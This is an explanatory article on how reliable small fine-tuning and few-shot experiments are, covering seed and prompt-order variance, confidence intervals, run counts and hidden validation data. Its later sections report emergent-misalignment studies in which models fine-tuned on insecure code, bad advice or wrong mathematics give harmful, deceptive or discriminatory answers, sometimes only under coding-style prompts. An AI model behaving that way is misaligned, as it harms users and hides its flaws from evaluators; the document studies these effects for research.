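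The largest gains came from supplying knowledge the model lacked. The researchers collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, continued the model's pretraining on a mixture that included them, and then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9 to 14 points. More epochs of fine-tuning alone helped only marginally. Remedies for the other causes added 1 to 3 points.

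This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model learned single facts slowly and became somewhat less accurate on facts it had already learned. It also limits what careful selection can achieve. If a base model has learned little about a rare disease, fine-tuning it on 100 excellent answers written by an expert may teach it an expert's tone before it learns the medicine.

Small sets have therefore worked best in the cases at the top of the table below. Where an entry gives a range for the number of examples, the scores are for the smallest and largest sets. The T5 scores on SQuAD 2 and TriviaQA are from the model with 800 million parameters, and the grammar result is from Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages.

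| What fine-tuning had to supply | Task | Examples used | Base model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Answer as a chat assistant | 1,000 | LLaMA 65B | Equal or preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons |
| Format | Hold a conversation | 30 dialogues, added to the 1,000 | LLaMA 65B | Excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1% |
| Access to an existing skill | Competition mathematics (s1) | 1,000, chosen from 59,029 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% |
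| Access to an existing skill | Competition mathematics (LIMO) | 817, chosen from tens of millions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% |
| A skill the base model largely lacked | Competition mathematics (LIMO) | The same 817 | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | AIME score of 10.0% |
| A new skill | Find answers in a passage (SQuAD 2) | 32 to 2,048 | T5 | Score rose from 39.4 to 78.9 |
| A new skill | Recognize strings from an artificial grammar | Hundreds, such as 512 | 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters | Almost perfect |
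| A specialised business skill | Leasing and security tasks | 5,000 to 15,000 | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | Loss fell by about 20% and 8% |
| New knowledge | Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 32 to 2,048 | T5 | Score went from 12.0 to 10.7 |

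## How much does a small-data result depend on chance and on the experimenter's choices?

A result from a few dozen examples can depend heavily on chance. In a 2021 study, changing only the order of four examples in a prompt moved the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. In a 2020 study, almost half of the attempts to fine-tune BERT on a small dataset did little better than guessing. The swings are usually smaller in recent models, and some of the older ones came from poor training settings, not from a lack of data. But even a swing of a few points can be as large as the effect a small experiment is meant to detect. Many "few-shot" results also relied on labelled examples that were not counted as shots.

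### Four reasons for a different score

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on 32 film reviews and measures 70% accuracy on 200 others. Someone who repeats the experiment might get a different score because they:

- drew a different 32 reviews;
- used the same reviews in a different order, or a different random seed;
- chose another prompt wording, learning rate or number of epochs;
- tested the model on a different 200 reviews.

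A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) notes that researchers often use one seed to control both the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights.

The experimenter controls the wording and settings, unlike the other items on the list. Chance is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so chance errors tend to cancel out over many repetitions. But an experimenter who tries ten wordings and reports the best score will tend to report a score that is too high.

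### The order of examples in a prompt

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found accuracies from 54% to 93% when they gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled sentences from film reviews. They drew ten sets of four sentences and tried each set in all 24 orders. The order could affect accuracy as much as the choice of sentences. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples in the prompt, and with every prompt format they tried.

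"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) traced the variation in GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to three biases. The model was more likely to predict labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words that were common in its pretraining data. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model classified almost 90% of new reviews as negative. On a task with 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

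These biases mostly shift all the model's answers in the same direction, so Zhao and colleagues could correct them without more labels. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which an unbiased model should rate as equally likely to be positive or negative. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a review by the same label's probability for "N/A". A review that the model rates 60% positive then gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it less dependent on the prompt.

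The model's size can greatly affect how much scores vary. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) also varied the examples and their order. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the scores was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 but only 0.6 for the full GPT-3. On a test of whether a sentence is subjective, however, the full model's standard deviation was 7.3 points. The full model's figures come from only two sets of examples in 12 orders each, because testing it was expensive.

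An order of prompt examples that works well in one paper may not work well with a different model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2.

Part of the effect that researchers attributed to the order of examples in the prompt may have come from other factors. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, changed the order ten times under each of 20 fixed combinations of the other factors. With a single combination, order appeared to give Google's Flan-T5 a standard deviation of 3.0 points on film reviews, but the average over all 20 was 0.9, compared with 2.1 for the choice of examples. Order mattered more on tasks with many labels. The choice of examples was usually the most important factor, but it mattered less as the number of examples in the prompt grew.

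### Has prompting become more stable?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured how much the order and the choice of prompt examples affected scores in 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. For each task they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders and tested every prompt on 500 questions. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.3 for order and 2.0 for examples.

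That is far below the 10.7 points for the small GPT-3, but the tasks were different. Both studies included AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, where the standard deviation was 4.8 points for the small GPT-3 and 1.7 for the full one. For the 2025 models, the order and the choice of examples each gave a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. These models, most of them much smaller than the full GPT-3, therefore varied less than the small GPT-3 but no less than the full one. Longer prompts may help more. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which models became much less sensitive to order when given hundreds of demonstrations.

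How much a model's accuracy varies with the wording of a prompt depends partly on how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 wordings on seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model write out its answer and had another model judge it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Scores on mathematics questions were also stable under careful rule-based scoring.

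This is good evidence that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. It's less reassuring for someone who classifies film reviews by comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible", since that resembles the scoring that varied so much. Even when the average is stable, the model can also get a question right under one wording and wrong under another. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, the model was right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 on only 73% of them.

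### Was small data to blame for unstable fine-tuning?

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the order of the training data and the starting values of the new output layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's weights. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and 0.3 points on a film-review dataset with 67,000. Data order and starting weights contributed about equally to the variation.

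In some runs on the smaller datasets, the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. Others were lucky, and the best of 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3% on 277 questions, seven points above an earlier published result for the same model. But Dodge and colleagues chose that run by its score on those questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

The obvious explanation was that the datasets were too small. Two groups showed in 2020 that much of the trouble came from the training procedure. BERT's developers had used a modified version of Adam, a common method for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, in effect multiplying the learning rate at step t by

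√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The modified version left out this correction, which is a factor of 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Its updates were therefore about three times too large at the first step, more than six times too large at the tenth, and still 1.3 times too large at the thousandth. Three epochs on RTE in batches of 16 take about 470 steps, so training ended before the error had faded. On a large dataset, most of the training takes place after the error has faded.

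Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT with and without the Adam optimizer's bias correction, using 50 seeds for each version. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the variation. Several popular software libraries had copied the version without it, so many researchers had the same problem without knowing it.

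In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested the effect of dataset size by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuning BERT with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, the variation between runs fell almost to the full-data level, so most of the extra instability came from training for too few steps. The models were still less accurate than those trained on the full data.

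They recommended the corrected version of Adam, a low learning rate and 20 epochs instead of three. The table compares this recipe with the usual one over 25 seeds. RTE is scored by accuracy, MRPC by F1, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, by a correlation that is zero for guessing.

| Dataset | Usual recipe, mean | Standard deviation | New recipe, mean | Standard deviation |
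|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues also found that longer training helped when data was scarce. With 1,000 MNLI examples, it raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% and cut the standard deviation from 4.2 points to 1.1. An experimenter who had tried only three epochs might have concluded that 1,000 examples were too few to learn the task.

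Neither group tested sets as small as 32 examples, and changing the seed shows only part of the variation. When Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, the most important factors were which 1,000 examples had labels and how the data were divided into training, validation and test sets. Training five times on the same 32 reviews doesn't show how another 32 would have done.

### Random seeds in recent models

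In recent work, repeated fine-tuning runs often differ by less than a point. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs of a LoRA method on Qwen2.5-7B. On a smaller model, runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, because the hardware did not do the calculations the same way each time. For small training sets, *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for Qwen3 models trained on 200 sequences. But the Qwen3 figures come from a baseline that replaced the input text with random numbers, so they may not apply to ordinary training.

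Larger swings still occur. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 on RTE over five seeds, a standard deviation of 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low run, the model did much worse on logic and left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. They used 59,107 training examples, so a large dataset does not rule out a bad run. Before finding this, they had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between training recipes and building new datasets in response.

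The choice of random seed can make it look as if more training data improves a model. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. Its error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The apparent benefit disappeared when they repeated the training with three new seeds, which gave average error rates of 3.97% with 2,000 examples, 4.03% with 2,348, and 4.07% with both 2,600 and 3,000. One of the original improvements had been statistically significant, but the significance test accounted only for chance in the test questions, not for chance in training.

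Training settings also affect stability. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, LoRA scored lower, and in one model, one method's standard deviation was five times the other's. When the learning rates were chosen for the task, every LoRA run came within a point of the typical result for full fine-tuning.

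When the settings suit the task, fine-tuning therefore seems to have become more consistent since 2020, but one run in several may still go badly. Most of these measurements used thousands of training examples, so they don't show how much results would vary with 32 or 100 examples.

### How precise is a score from 200 test items?

An accuracy of 70% on 200 reviews is an estimate of what the model would score on all similar reviews. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p on n test items is

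p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model classifies 70% of 200 test reviews correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, or 64% to 76%, because 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Halving the interval takes four times as many test reviews, and an interval of ±2 points takes about 2,000. Someone with only 32 labelled reviews to train on is unlikely to have 2,000 for testing.

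Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. If each model has its own 200 test reviews, the difference has to be about nine points to be statistically significant. Testing both on the same reviews helps because neither model gets an easier set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the uncertainty in the difference was usually about the same as in one model's score. That would reduce the required difference from nine points to about six.

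Wang also analyzes HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference in scores must be at least 11 points to be significant if the models are tested on separate sets of problems, or 8 points if they are tested on the same set. Averaging over many answers to each problem can lower that threshold to between 2 and 4 points, but it doesn't show how the models would do on different problems.

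Variation between training runs combines with the sampling error of the test set. If the runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and the test set adds one of 3.2, the total is √(5² + 3.2²), or 5.9 points. The 95% interval for a single run that scores 70% is then about ±12 points, or 58% to 82%.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Repeated runs make it possible to tell a better method from a lucky run. If each of two methods has n runs and the scores have a standard deviation of s, the average difference is statistically significant when it exceeds

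t × s × √(2 / n)

The multiplier t comes from a standard table and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from few runs. It is 2.31 with five runs of each method and 2.00 with 30. If s is 5 points, the threshold is 2.31 × 5 × √(2/5) = 7.3 points with five runs and 2.00 × 5 × √(2/30) = 2.6 points with 30.

If the true difference were exactly at the threshold, the measured difference would be significant only about half the time, because chance would lower it as often as raise it. The last column of the table gives the true difference that an experiment would detect four times out of five.

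| Runs of each method | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 30 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

One run of each method is not enough to calculate s, the standard deviation across runs. If s is known from earlier work, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations, or almost 14 points here.

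Estimates of s from a few runs are unreliable. In *AQLoRA*, the estimated ratio between two methods' variances was 71 after three runs of each, but 1.2 after six. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, nine times out of ten, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either.

Small training sets make it cheap to repeat a run. T-Few cost about $2 to train, so 30 runs would cost about $60. But measuring the effect of drawing different examples requires a new set for each run, and 30 separate sets of 32 reviews require 960 labels.

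### Labelled examples that the count leaves out

Researchers can describe a method as "32-shot" even if they used thousands of other labelled examples to choose the prompt or the training settings. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called this tuned few-shot learning. They put GPT-3 in this category because Brown and colleagues had used validation data to choose prompt wordings and numbers of demonstrations. They defined true few-shot learning as the case where the experimenter makes every choice using only the few examples provided. Some earlier researchers said they had used no validation set, but Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone could have designed such elaborate methods without one.

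They tested two ways of choosing a prompt from only a few labelled examples. Both score each candidate by how well the model predicts some of the examples from the others. Cross-validation with five examples works like this:

1. Set aside one example and put the other four in the prompt.
2. Calculate the loss, −log p, on the right answer to the example set aside.
3. Repeat until each example has been set aside once, then average the five losses.
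4. Do the same for every candidate prompt and choose the one with the lowest average.

With minimum description length, the model predicts the first answer with no examples in the prompt, the second with the first example, the third with the first two, and so on. The experimenter again averages the losses and chooses the prompt with the lowest average. The name comes from data compression, where an answer takes less space to store if the model gives it a higher probability. The table shows which examples are in the prompt for each prediction.

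| Example to predict | Cross-validation | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The order of examples also affects the loss, so Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 possible orders. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind.

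Both methods did only slightly better than choosing a prompt at random. On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. About a quarter of the time, accuracy with the chosen prompt was some 13% lower than with an average prompt. Using up to 40 examples instead of five brought no consistent improvement in the smaller models tested.

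The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat overstated, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompts by their accuracy on held-out questions, and a prompt can score highest partly by luck. That luck would not explain why the two methods barely beat choosing a prompt at random.

Fine-tuning results also depended on settings chosen with extra validation data. ADAPET, a successor to PET, fine-tunes ALBERT on 32 examples, but its developers had used validation data to decide when to stop training and what share of words to mask. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these two settings on four training sets. The best combinations averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE. Choosing settings by cross-validation gave an average of 73.0, and choosing by minimum description length gave 73.4, both slightly worse than choosing at random (73.9). Performance was 2% to 10% below that of the best settings,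 depending on the task. ADAPET's published three-point lead over PET disappeared when its settings were chosen without validation data.

### Can fixed recipes and hidden test answers solve the problem?

One response is to settle the training recipe in advance, as with Mosbach and colleagues' 20-epoch recipe for BERT. Perez and colleagues accepted this only if the recipe did not come from the same benchmark, because its settings would then already reflect the validation data. If it came from other datasets, they counted it as a different kind of few-shot learning that should not be compared directly with methods that had no such help. That distinction matters for comparing methods fairly, but for someone with 32 film reviews and a new task, a recipe tested elsewhere is a good way to avoid choosing settings from so few examples.

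Perez and colleagues also wanted benchmarks to release a few labelled examples and keep the test answers private. RAFT works this way, so T-Few's good result there did not depend on validation data from the same tasks.

Experimenters can also choose a prompt without using labels. Lu and colleagues had the model write sample inputs, then favoured the example orders that led it to spread its answers more evenly over the labels. On film reviews, this raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, close to the 86.1% of the best orders. The method suits tasks with balanced labels, but might favour the wrong order if 95% of the real cases had the same label.

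Labelled examples make it much easier to choose an order for the demonstrations. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders and found that about 250 labelled examples were enough to pick one close to the best. A prompt with eight demonstrations would then depend on 258 labelled examples, and the experimenter could have used the other 250 for fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should count validation examples as training data and compare methods that use the same total number of labelled examples.

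## Which general conclusions can a small fine-tuning experiment support?

A small fine-tuning experiment can show that a particular model learns a particular behaviour from a particular set of examples. It can rarely show that a behaviour is impossible to learn, or that other models would respond to the same examples in the same way. Repeating the runs and testing on enough questions to rule out luck doesn't change this. The fifth step of the argument, that findings from one small training set hold for models in general, therefore needs evidence from larger datasets, other models, other tasks and other ways of measuring the result.

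### Why success is more informative than failure

If a model fine-tuned on 100 labelled complaints sorts new complaints correctly, that one counterexample refutes the claim that 100 examples are never enough for such a task. If the model fails, 100 examples may still be enough, because a different 100, a better learning rate or another model might have worked. The failure also doesn't show that 1,000 examples would fail, or that the model lacks the ability.

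Successful fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't show where the model's ability came from. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and then trained the affected model further on harmless examples. After 200 examples, the model had stopped giving harmful answers on their test. But GPT-4o had answered harmlessly before it was trained on insecure code, so the 200 examples are very unlikely to have taught it how. Even harmless data unrelated to alignment could reverse the effect.

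### When more data changes the answer

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how a method's advantage depends on the amount of training data. The "prompt" in their title is the wording used in fill-in-the-blank fine-tuning, so they did not test in-context learning. They compared this kind of fine-tuning with fine-tuning that adds a new output layer. With each method, they trained RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on 10, 15, 20, 32 and increasingly more examples, up to the full dataset, four times at each size.

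To express the advantage as a number of examples, they compared how many each method needed for the same accuracy:

advantage = 1 / (a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_layer(a) − n_blank(a)] da

Here n(a) is the number of training examples a method needs to reach accuracy a, and the integral runs from a₁ to a₂, the range of accuracies that both methods reach. Suppose the fill-in method reaches 70% with 100 examples and 80% with 500, while the new output layer needs 300 and 900. The gap is 200 examples at 70% and 400 at 80%. If both curves are straight lines between these points, the fill-in method's average advantage is 300 examples.

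The table gives results for five tasks. For the last column, Le Scao and Rush replaced meaningful answer words, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names.

| Task | Advantage with meaningful words | Advantage with first names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 |
| CB | 90 | 12 |
| WiC | −424 | −70 |

On large datasets, the fill-in method still needed many fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, but it raised accuracy by less, because an extra 3,500 examples help far more when added to 100 than when added to all 392,702 in MNLI. An experimenter who compared the two methods only at 100 examples would measure a real gap in accuracy but would be wrong to expect the same gap at 100,000.

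The explanation for a result can also change with the amount of data. When first names replaced the meaningful answer words, most of the method's advantage disappeared on CB, which has only 250 examples. Almost all of it remained on MNLI, apparently because the model had enough data to learn what the names stood for. Someone who had only small datasets might conclude that the method works because of the meaning of the answer words, which is at most part of the explanation.

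The results also varied by task. On WiC, the fill-in method needed more examples than the new output layer. On MultiRC, the model with the new output layer never did better than always giving the most common answer, even with all 919 training examples. The same model did better with the fill-in method, so this failure doesn't show that 919 examples are too few for RoBERTa to learn the task. All these comparisons use the best of the four runs at each size, so a single run would often do worse.

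### How many examples does it take to misalign a model?

Emergent misalignment is a harder case for small experiments, because the behaviour being studied differs from the one in the training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared dataset sizes using 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. For each selection of examples, they trained 12 versions with different starting weights and data orders.

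After training on the whole set, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on 1% of the examples (59) produced little misalignment, while training on a random 5% (295) produced a slightly higher rate than the whole set did. A study that used only 59 examples would therefore have missed the effect.

The choice of examples also mattered. The researchers estimated each example's influence by comparing the direction in which it moved the weights with the direction that made misaligned answers more likely. Training on 5% of the data gave misalignment rates from about 20% to about 60%, depending on which 5% they used. All the examples were bad advice, so an experimenter might have thought them interchangeable.

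The failure with 59 examples was partly due to too little training. The researchers trained for one epoch in batches of 16, so 59 examples gave only four gradient steps, compared with 369 for the full set. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, so if they kept that schedule for the smallest runs, those runs ended before it reached its maximum. When they repeated the examples to match the number of steps in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% still produced almost none. The effect therefore has no fixed minimum number of distinct examples.

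A run can also be too short to show the effect even when the model has learned its task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply as training continued. A researcher who stopped after eight steps could have wrongly concluded that training on insecure code had no side effects.

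It isn't clear how generally models can learn the task without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate the two when they trained models on reckless medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

### Does the result hold for other models?

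Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds, and three others showed it with only one. Both of the consistent models had more than 200 billion parameters, so someone who tested a few smaller models might have concluded that the effect was peculiar to GPT-4o.

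Fine-tuning on insecure code often fails to make small models misaligned, but that failure is specific to the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, an Alignment Forum post, reports the effect in nine models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on every dataset tested. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the insecure code results that small models cannot become misaligned.

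Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, before and after training. Their score is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% is half the largest possible rise, so Δ is 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A study of any one of these models would have given a poor estimate for the others. Model size did not predict the effect either, since the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model was more affected than the much larger Llama model.

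Domingues and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA on 13 datasets, and its rate of bad behaviour hardly changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. They confirmed that training had converged and that the LoRA weights were active during the test. But they suggested a reason that has little to do with the model's values, which is that their version of LoRA left unchanged an important part of the 48 layers, out of 64, that don't use full attention. Full fine-tuning might have affected the model more, so their conclusion applies only to this kind of LoRA training on these datasets. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

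Some results do carry over from one model to another, but showing this requires testing more than one model. On Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages, fine-tuning worked almost perfectly in all 18 models, and larger models had no advantage.

### Does the result depend on the test?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT. Their broad training set contained tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly from websites where users had posted them. About 70 crowd workers compared the best imitation model's replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

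The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, which asks for facts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad set made the models less accurate, but crowd workers thought they were nearly as good as ChatGPT or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% with the smallest amount of imitation data in that comparison, and more data could not raise it further. Workers without expertise could easily miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

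This happened with a large, broad training set, but it is a particular risk for small experiments because a model can pick up a style from few examples and readers tend to reward that style. If an experiment measures only how much people like the replies, 100 examples may seem to have taught a model far more than they did. The targeted set shows that fine-tuning could also raise accuracy with far fewer examples than the broad set, as long as they resembled the test.

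An unsuitable test can also hide a change. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions, which Betley and colleagues selected because they drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein report that GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on these questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues' models averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, but the measure of discrimination had risen by 0.18. After training on wrong mathematics, the rate was again zero, but the measure of deception had risen by 0.31.

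In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code was trained further on 10,000 harmless examples. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test, but still gave them on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled a coding task. Likewise, the GPT-4o model that seemed cured after training on 200 examples passed one test, but might have given misaligned answers if the test had used a coding prompt.

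Scoring rules can affect the results even when the questions and answers stay the same. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers using different AI judges and different rules for answers exactly on the threshold. The measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A small study could report or dismiss an effect depending only on these scoring choices.

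### Had the model already learned the task?

A model that does well after training on 100 examples may have been trained on thousands more in pretraining. Li and Flanigan checked for this task contamination in several ways, including comparing dates and asking instruction-tuned models to write out training examples for a task. They treated success as a sign that the model had been trained on some. In 51 pairings of a model with a dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no examples. The model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer in only one of those pairings.

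This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a capable model might invent a plausible film review and label without having seen the dataset, so the filter may have removed the best models. The filter also could not detect contamination in models without instruction tuning, which don't follow a request for examples.

The researchers also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, and the model scored 10.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of a film-review task, on which it scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples, so general instruction tuning may have caused much of the improvement. Isolating the effect of the few task examples would require a version of each model trained on the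 same data without them.

Li and Flanigan tested prompting, but the same problem affects fine-tuning. Testing the model before fine-tuning can show that it could already do the task, but a low score is less conclusive because the prompt may fail to elicit a skill the model has. To claim that the training examples taught a new skill, an experimenter needs a task the model can't have seen, such as an invented language or data created after its pretraining.

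### The case for small experiments

Small experiments take little compute, so researchers can repeat and vary them. A single run in Le Scao and Rush's study usually took under an hour on one GPU, so they could do 1,892 runs and measure whole learning curves on eight tasks. One large run on each task would have produced a more accurate model but would not have shown how performance depends on the amount of data.

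Small fine-tuning experiments are also well suited to showing that a risk or a remedy exists. If 295 pieces of bad advice can misalign a model, a developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because it is small. Establishing this doesn't require testing 100 models. Finding out whether most models would be affected would take a different study.

Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about misalignment research in general. They argue that the evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. A claim about what a model did in a test needs less support than a claim about its effects in practice or the mechanism inside it. By that standard, a single small run can be good research if its conclusion is equally modest.

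### A worked example: 100 examples and no effect

Suppose a team wants to know whether training on bad career advice causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tune one seven-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of such advice, for one epoch in batches of 16. They then ask it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and none of the 440 answers is harmful.

The experiment can support the claim that, after seven gradient steps on these 100 examples, this model gave no harmful answers on this test. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would be about 3/440, or 0.7%. Ten answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the true limit is higher.

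From 100 examples, the team can't claim that bad career advice is harmless, that the model resists misalignment, or that 1,000 examples would have had no effect. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, 59 examples had little effect and 295 had a large one. The team's dataset falls between those sizes, so a slightly larger one might have had a strong effect.

These additional runs would tell them more:

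| Added run or test | What the team would learn |
|---|---|
| Test the untuned model on the same 44 questions | Whether fine-tuning changed the rate at all |
| Ask the tuned model for career advice | Whether it learned to give bad advice in the first place |
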